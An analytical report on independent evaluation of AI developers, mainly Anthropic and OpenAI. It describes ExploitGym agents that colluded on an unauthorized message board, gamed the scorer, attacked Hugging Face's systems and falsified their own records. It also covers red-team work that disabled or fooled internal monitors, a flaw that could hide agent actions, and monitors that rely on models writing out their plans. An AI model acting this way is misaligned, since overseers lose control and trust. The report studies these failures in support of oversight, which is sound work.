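This is effectively a safety case, although it isn't called one. If one claim is wrong, the others are supposed to limit the damage. For example, if a model has bad aims that Anthropic missed, monitoring might still catch it.

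A reviewer should check whether the claims could fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of general hidden misalignment and safeguards would fail in 40% of such cases. The risk is then 2%. But a model that could hide its aims throughout Anthropic's tests might also be unusually good at fooling monitors. If the safeguards failed against such a model 80% of the time, the risk would be 4% with the same model and safeguards. These figures are invented, but any argument of this form depends on whether the developer estimated the failure rate for models that would get past its tests.

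For the third claim, Anthropic uses four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that it designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. It is more cautious about some of these than others. For instance, it says the experiments show only that general hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

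Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks. Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The models might also recognize tests more often than it thinks, which would weaken several of the claims at once, because a model could both hide its abilities and behave well while being watched. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a weak check since the models being assessed are Claude models.

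On October 20, METR staff published their opinion as outside reviewers in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change any of their conclusions during its check of the text.

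METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but disagreed with its argument. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers might think that current models are too limited to cause a catastrophe and still find gaps in the developer's argument, so their agreement with the conclusion doesn't amount to approval of the method. If Anthropic uses the same method for a more capable model, it could conclude that the risk is low when it no longer is.

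A reviewer who only reads a company's report can often spot a missing threat or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence, but is unlikely to spot a badly run experiment or an unreported unfavorable result. Suppose Anthropic reported that a monitor caught 95% of harmful actions in a test. The reviewer could ask whether 95% was enough and whether the test was realistic, but could not check the figure against the test records.

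METR has had access to more information in other reviews. In March, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy and other materials to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Access to non-public material has not kept METR from disagreeing with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support the company's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research.

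METR also examined the August report's section on automated research, this time with extensive non-public data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the level of ability that is supposed to prompt further precautions. This disagreement is more useful than a general doubt about methods because Anthropic can answer it with data. The greater access also made METR's findings harder for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the longer accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

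The October reviewers started work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Their review provides evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument that people can notice misbehavior and stop it in time, but almost no direct evidence about whether people can do this.

### Testing the monitors at work

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run inside a company without its authorization. METR stated that none of the four companies had removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

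If only one developer reports that its agents have broken the rules, its models may be worse than other developers' or its staff may have looked harder. An evaluator who reviews four developers at once, asking each the same questions, has a better chance of telling which explanation is right than one who reviews a single company at a time. Reviewing them together also makes it harder for a developer to present an industry-wide problem as solved just because its own report doesn't mention it.

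In the most informative part of the evaluation, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehavior, according to METR (2026). The researcher posed as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

The researcher had the advantage of planning attacks in private, while current models do much of their planning in a written chain of thought that a monitor can read. METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

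METR's reassurance therefore depends on models continuing to write down their plans. If a later model could do more of its planning without writing, it would be in nearly the same position as the researcher, and the monitors that seemed adequate in March might fail. The evaluation was a better test of control than a benchmark score or a written argument because it examined an actual safeguard and identified the condition under which that safeguard works. A reviewer could have read an accurate description of the monitors without discovering how easily a person could get past them.

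The assessment covered four companies over one month. Less than four months later, agents at one of them attacked another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a practice program by exploiting one particular flaw. The instructions ruled out other methods, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

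On the evening of July 8, an agent set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

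Most of the agents' activity was about cheating. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They were reluctant to submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have submitted the flag and received full marks, so everything they did next was unnecessary even for cheating.

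Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. One agent coordinated the work, sending roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but produce information for the rest. Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent probably could not have.

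On July 11, the agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked. By that afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, which accounted for roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

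Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal the answers. The agents' behavior fits this explanation. They had spent more than two days studying the scorer before the attack, and many were already very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use.

The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. They wanted a passing score, and a real company had something that might help them get it. Like the machine that disables its off switch to fetch coffee, they didn't need to hate people or plan to seize power to act this way.

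The investigators found that the impossible tasks in ExploitGym had driven agents to look widely for ways to cheat. But people give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work too. A customer might ask for a program that meets two contradictory requirements, or for data that doesn't exist. An agent under human control should report that it can't do the task. Removing the impossible tasks would improve the benchmark, but it wouldn't make these agents any safer elsewhere.

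### Six days on site

OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation on July 29. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract with METR for the case. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six. They published their report on August 26.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and any concealment. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior.

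The investigators received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They were free to describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company.

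The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Almost any agent found that way would have taken part in the attack, so the transcripts were of little use for estimating what share of the agents did. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. The investigators then traced 100 random messages back to their senders, a check they could not have made if they had stopped after two days. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

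Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all of them would take that person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made many mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

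Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts also created a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Most or all of the others ran on an internal research model. The investigators found that Sol's accounts often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change as something innocent, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident that they would have noticed.

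This weakens some findings more than others. The number of agents that used the board is more reliable than any single anecdote, because a simple search can count the messages and a person can check a sample of them. A story about why a particular agent changed its mind may depend on excerpts that Sol chose and explained. The finding on motive falls in between, since it rests partly on what Sol selected and partly on what hundreds of agents visibly spent their time doing.

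The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious attempt. They thought it unlikely that they had missed much more ambitious ones, because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts too. In the reasoning they saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not human readers, but false records mislead human readers too.

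### What the investigators could not settle

The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under slightly different conditions to find out what it would have done. The agreed questions didn't cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, how their behavior had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

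OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also did not cover the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not verify its claims. They never learned why a large number of agents stopped at about the same time early on July 12.

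Mother Jones rightly called the result "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators themselves had called their report "brief" and their answers "preliminary". Just before the work began, METR had proposed a far more thorough investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The investigation of the attack was a fairly good inquiry of this narrower kind, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the full investigation.

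Wijk and colleagues acknowledged another limit. METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They stood by their substantive claims but wrote that these concerns had affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, and a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

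Outside scrutiny can help before anyone has reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30.

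The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. They might not have found it if they hadn't been preparing records for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

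### Which conditions of control failed

People at OpenAI had instructed the agents to work alone, use one particular flaw and stay off everyone else's computers. The agents broke all three limits, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. One possible excuse is that agents on the board received requests from each other and may have mistaken them for instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this behavior. The investigation did not cover that question either.

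People also failed to see what was happening in time, even though the agents wrote down their plans in plain language and discussed them with each other for more than two days before the attack. OpenAI's later replay of the attack through its expanded monitoring suggests that the signs were readable and that the monitoring at the time was inadequate.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on July 13, two days after the attack began. There is no finding that the agents resisted being shut down. OpenAI could presumably have ended the runs at any point, but no one realized there was a reason to.

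It is less clear whether anyone was in a position to answer for the result. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents with strong hacking skills on a benchmark in which a third of the tasks may have been impossible. It had deliberately turned off the filters that block hacking requests so that it could measure what the models could do, and the investigators thought these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Tracing requires one person who both understood the danger and was answerable for it, and nobody asked the investigators to find out whether OpenAI had such a person.

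## What evaluators are allowed to see inside the company

An evaluator can check a claim only if it has access to the evidence for it. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report from its text alone, so they could criticize the argument but couldn't test the facts behind it. For its review of the section on automated research, METR could draw on the 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This access let METR dispute a point of fact, namely whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

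### Levels of access

Suppose an AI agent that its developer uses internally turns off the log of its actions, finishes its task, and turns the log back on. How much an outside evaluator could learn about this depends on what the developer lets them examine.

| What the evaluator can examine | Question about control | What it could reveal about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Does the model keep to the limits people set? | Whether the released version switches off logs in a test |
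| Unreleased model | Does it keep to them while only the company is using it? | Whether the version now at work in the company does so |
| Checkpoints | Could people have noticed the problem earlier? | When in training the behavior appeared |
| Training data and records | Did training teach the goals people intended? | Whether switching off logs ever earned a higher score |
| Transcripts of internal use | Does the model keep to its limits in real work? | How often this has happened, and what the agent did meanwhile |
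| Code | Can people see and stop what the model does? | Whether an agent can switch off the log without setting off an alarm |
| Staff | Does someone understand the system and have the authority to stop it? | Who knew about the weakness |
| Internal messages | Did that person act on the warnings? | What people knew and decided at the time |

The rows on models and training mostly describe the AI system, while those on code, staff and messages mostly describe the company. Outside testers have usually worked only with models, so they could find out that a model misbehaves, but not whether anyone at the company had noticed or what the company did about it.

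OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. An outside evaluator with the same training records could check whether the signs increased and whether the company responded.

Transcripts of real work are valuable because a model may behave differently in a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model that notices a test to behave better in it. An outsider who had only the test results would have judged those models too harshly. The outsider could also judge another model too leniently, and would discover the error only from records of real use.

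Transcripts are only as reliable as the software that records them, which is a strong reason to let evaluators see the code. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and said developers should protect their logging and monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had already falsified records of their own actions.

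METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. This flaw would be very hard to find by reading transcripts, because an agent that exploited it would leave no trace in them. The researchers also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

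The two researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, while the company was already expanding it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The main practical argument for embedding evaluators permanently is that evaluators can't verify changes after they leave, and a company changes its systems faster than anyone can arrange a new visit.

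Access to staff helps evaluators partly because outsiders can't ask for a document they have never heard of. "They help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer may know that a monitor crashed and stayed down for a weekend, or that a team ran an experiment twice and reported the better result.

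Messages have an advantage over interviews because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. After an incident, a manager may sincerely remember being worried all along, but a message from the week before might show that the manager told a colleague to ignore the alerts. If someone asks who at OpenAI was accountable for the Hugging Face attack, much of the answer will probably be in the company's messages.

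### METR's proposal

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed a method for assessing the alignment of a company's models without waiting for an incident. Evaluators would first survey the serious misbehavior already on record and then test whether that record understates the risk. The aim was to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

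The survey alone wouldn't be enough, because a company's records of misbehavior contain only what somebody noticed. Suppose a company's monitors have flagged 30 serious cases in a million transcripts. Evaluators pick 10,000 of the transcripts at random, study them much more closely than the monitors did, and find three serious cases. At that rate, the full million would contain about 300, ten times as many as the company knows about. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to cast doubt on the company's count.

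Even a complete record would cover only situations that have already come up. An agent that switched off a log to save time might do something much worse if it had more to gain, and evaluators would have to run experiments to find out. For these, METR wants access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", which would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Evaluators could then reconstruct the circumstances in which a model misbehaved, change one detail and run the model again. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't do this with the main model.

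Evaluators would also need a lot of computing power, since AI systems would have to do most of the reading. METR reportedly asked for enough to process about 400 million input tokens a minute, though it thought less would probably do. At that rate, AI systems could read the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation in just over three minutes, assuming a million tokens per transcript.

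Evaluators need a lot of computing power because a developer with thousands of agents at work produces new transcripts all day. With a thousandth of that power, they could process 576 of these transcripts a day. A company could therefore open all its records but ration evaluators' computing power so that they still wouldn't find much.

METR also proposed that developers be open about any limits on access and let evaluators interview staff privately, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Privacy matters because an employee is unlikely to describe a manager's mistake in front of the manager or someone who reports to the manager.

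### What "employee-like" access means at Anthropic

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on September 12, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both described access like an employee's. That doesn't specify how much evaluators can see, because access varies widely among employees of the same company. Someone who works in recruitment, for example, can't download a model checkpoint. METR's comparison with "an employee studying similar questions" is more useful, because one can check whether the evaluators have the same access as the company's own safety researchers.

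Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named Accenture as the first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Faculty's planned tasks include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessing whether models behave as intended. But by mid-October the partnership was still at an early stage, and Faculty had less access than METR, which Anthropic brought in later.

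Anthropic announced METR's terms on October 15. Six METR employees have desks at the company, Anthropic hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This is a considerable advantage over a list of approved documents, because a METR researcher can hear about a problem in conversation and look into it the same day.

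Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators start with narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this stage, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

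Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network). The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Customers haven't agreed to let outsiders read their conversations, and a company that shares its lawyers' advice with outsiders may lose the right to keep it confidential in court. But these exclusions also limit what METR can check. If an agent causes trouble while working for a customer, METR may have to rely on Anthropic's description of what happened. After a serious incident, much of the internal discussion could go through the lawyers, which may prevent METR from seeing it.

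Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider could. It admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

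At one minute per transcript, six people would need almost 13 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts from Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents. Krell is right that METR can't audit everything. But evaluators who choose freely what to look at can follow the most worrying leads and randomly sample the rest, and the company can't know beforehand where they will look. Six evaluators with that freedom are probably more useful than sixty who have to work through the company's list.

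### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI published principles for outside assessment on September 22 and signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It promised them "deep access", which it defined, according to ITPro, as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. OpenAI limits access to subjects within the agreed scope, whereas Anthropic employees are supposed to treat METR as a colleague on any subject that isn't explicitly off limits.

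The table sets these agreements beside the earlier pilot at OpenAI and the arrangements at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Team and duration | Models and records | Contact with staff | Internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Attack the monitoring of internal agents | Two people, three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Not stated |
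| METR at Anthropic, research study | Measure how much AI speeds up AI research | Four people, 11 weeks | Private risk report and extensive non-public data | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, no end date stated | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, without customer data, privileged information or architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not stated |
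| Faculty at Anthropic | Test models and assess whether they behave as intended | Not stated | Less than METR at this stage | Not stated | Not stated |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Not stated | Narrow scope | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models could subvert their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Staff whom OpenAI approves | No Slack |
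| METR at OpenAI, embedded | Assess misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | No Slack |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No Slack |
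| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the inside of the model | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | No Slack |

METR's assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, but in depth. METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, search transcripts and run experiments to bring out bad behavior. Its stated aim is to find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, which applies the second half of METR's October proposal to a single run. Because the agreement covers the largest run to date, OpenAI can't instead offer a small run that showed little bad behavior. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR proposed, so METR won't see the worst behavior if a smaller run produced it.

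thezvi reports that OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitoring system, broader than the one in the summer, but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests first and leaving the company's use of them for later. If the tests cover deception thoroughly but hardly touch agents that work in groups, Transluce should be able to find the gap. Both sides intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would add information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This would be a big step because it would let outsiders examine a decision by the company's leaders as well as a model's behavior.

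### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to examine in detail, because Apollo had published the claims it wants to check six weeks earlier. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the broad idea of scheming down to subversion: whether models ever try to undermine the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. It argues that a developer can safely continue building frontier models only if it can confidently make four claims:

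1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To check the claim about training, Apollo needs training data and a record of what OpenAI changed during the run. If a model scored higher on a task by switching off a monitor, and OpenAI later removed the task, the finished model could still have learned to switch off monitors. The agreement provides for "relevant" training data and records of such changes. It matters a lot who decides what is relevant, because Apollo might want to find tasks that nobody at OpenAI considers suspicious.

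The claim about evaluations is the most familiar, and Apollo could partly check it from outside with access only to the model. Access to checkpoints and computing power makes the check much stronger. For example, Apollo can test versions of the model from before and after a stage of safety training to see whether the training removed a tendency to subvert or only made it harder to bring out.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, because a single unnoticed attempt would make it false. In the first stage, Apollo gets access to monitoring systems and the behavior those systems have flagged, which is enough to find out whether OpenAI has dismissed real attempts as false alarms. To find attempts that the monitors missed, Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but the published list for the first stage doesn't specifically include one.

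The claim about internal use also depends on the one about detection. If monitors would notice only half of all attempts, finding none during internal use is fairly weak evidence. So it makes sense for Apollo to cover evaluations, internal use and detectability in one report, and training incentives in another.

Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, OpenAI could still have a serious problem with control. For example, an agent that broke into another company's computers to finish a task, but left its own developer's safeguards alone, might not count as subversive. Apollo chose a narrow question in order to answer it properly, and confirming the claims would not prove that people control OpenAI's models.

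Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These grounds are broad, since almost any detail of how a frontier model works is intellectual property. However, Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should at least be able to see which of the four claims were affected by the missing information.

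### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several AI safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Von Arx objected that the four assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, for example with a complaint about OpenAI's safeguards, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

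The rule may discourage people from having conversations that OpenAI would have allowed. thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees will have noticed them. All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after hearing that auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access.

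thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems to me the most serious omission. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent. An evaluator with ordinary access to the company's systems could pick 50 jobs at random and see whether each one had a safety case, who approved it and how long the approval took. None of the current agreements covers this, although it would take a small team perhaps a few days.

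OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get formal statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

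It is reasonable for a company that has never had outsiders working inside it to start small while it learns how to do it, and these are credible organizations with worthwhile questions to investigate. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, called the METR work "extremely narrow" but considered the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to better ones. Still, the lack of standards is a poor excuse for the gap between the pledge and the agreements. There were no standards when Altman made the pledge in September either, and Anthropic gave METR much broader access without them a month before OpenAI signed.

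### Security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. Anyone who can copy a checkpoint could give it to a criminal or a foreign government, and an evaluator's laptop may be easier to break into than the developer's own network. In August 2026, METR disclosed two of its own security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an obvious target, and it will become a more attractive one as its access grows.

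The companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Even an honest researcher who has seen how one developer solved a training problem can hardly forget it while advising another. Anthropic therefore requires binding agreements and keeps the embedded METR team separate from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

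Some precautions protect secrets without hiding much from the evaluator. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, but they could still read the code and found serious flaws in it. Letting evaluators talk only to approved employees is harder to justify, since someone whom OpenAI trusts with its source code could presumably be trusted to talk to an engineer. Slack contains personal matters, legal advice and product plans as well as safety discussions, so a company has reasons not to open all of it. It could still open the channels where staff discuss training runs, monitoring and incidents.

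The hardest cases are those in which the secret itself affects the risk. A new architecture might let a model do much more of its thinking without writing it down. That design would be a valuable trade secret, but it would also be a reason to doubt monitors that rely on written plans. Anthropic keeps architecture off limits by default because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That could work well if METR knows what to ask for, but if METR doesn't know that the architecture has changed, it has to rely on someone at Anthropic to recognize that the change matters and disclose it.

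## Who pays the evaluators and who decides what is published

An evaluator that has seen all the evidence can still publish a milder report than the evidence supports, without anyone lying. The company being evaluated may have chosen the evaluator, may be paying for the work, and may do other business with it. The company may also edit the report, hire the evaluator's staff, and decide whether the evaluator can come back.

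### How dependence changes a finding

Choosing the evaluator can be enough by itself. Suppose five honest evaluators use different methods and would put the chance of a serious failure at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%. Their average is 5%. A company that knows their earlier work can pick one of the two lowest, and the public will then read an honest estimate of 1% or 2%. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the team. (The magazine has a conflict of its own, which it discloses. Its parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

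Payment matters mostly because evaluators want the next contract. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says an evaluator who publishes something unflattering has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" When a test gives an ambiguous result, the evaluator can spend three more weeks on it or report no clear evidence of a problem. Either would be honest, but the client will probably prefer the second. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff". His own group campaigns for government licensing of evaluators as a remedy.

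An evaluator's other business with the company can have the same effect. If the evaluator also helps sell the company's products, a bad report reduces sales in another of its departments. The people who run the tests may never think about this, but their managers set the budget and decide which doubts to spend another month investigating.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for future access, because it cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR has disclosed that its work on non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power"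 and can almost dictate terms.

Evaluators often accept less time than they need. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed to spend five business days evaluating OpenAI's Astra before the model's release. It reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator given a fifth of the necessary time can truthfully report finding nothing, even though a longer evaluation might have found a problem. SecureBio published the figures, so readers can at least give its result less weight.

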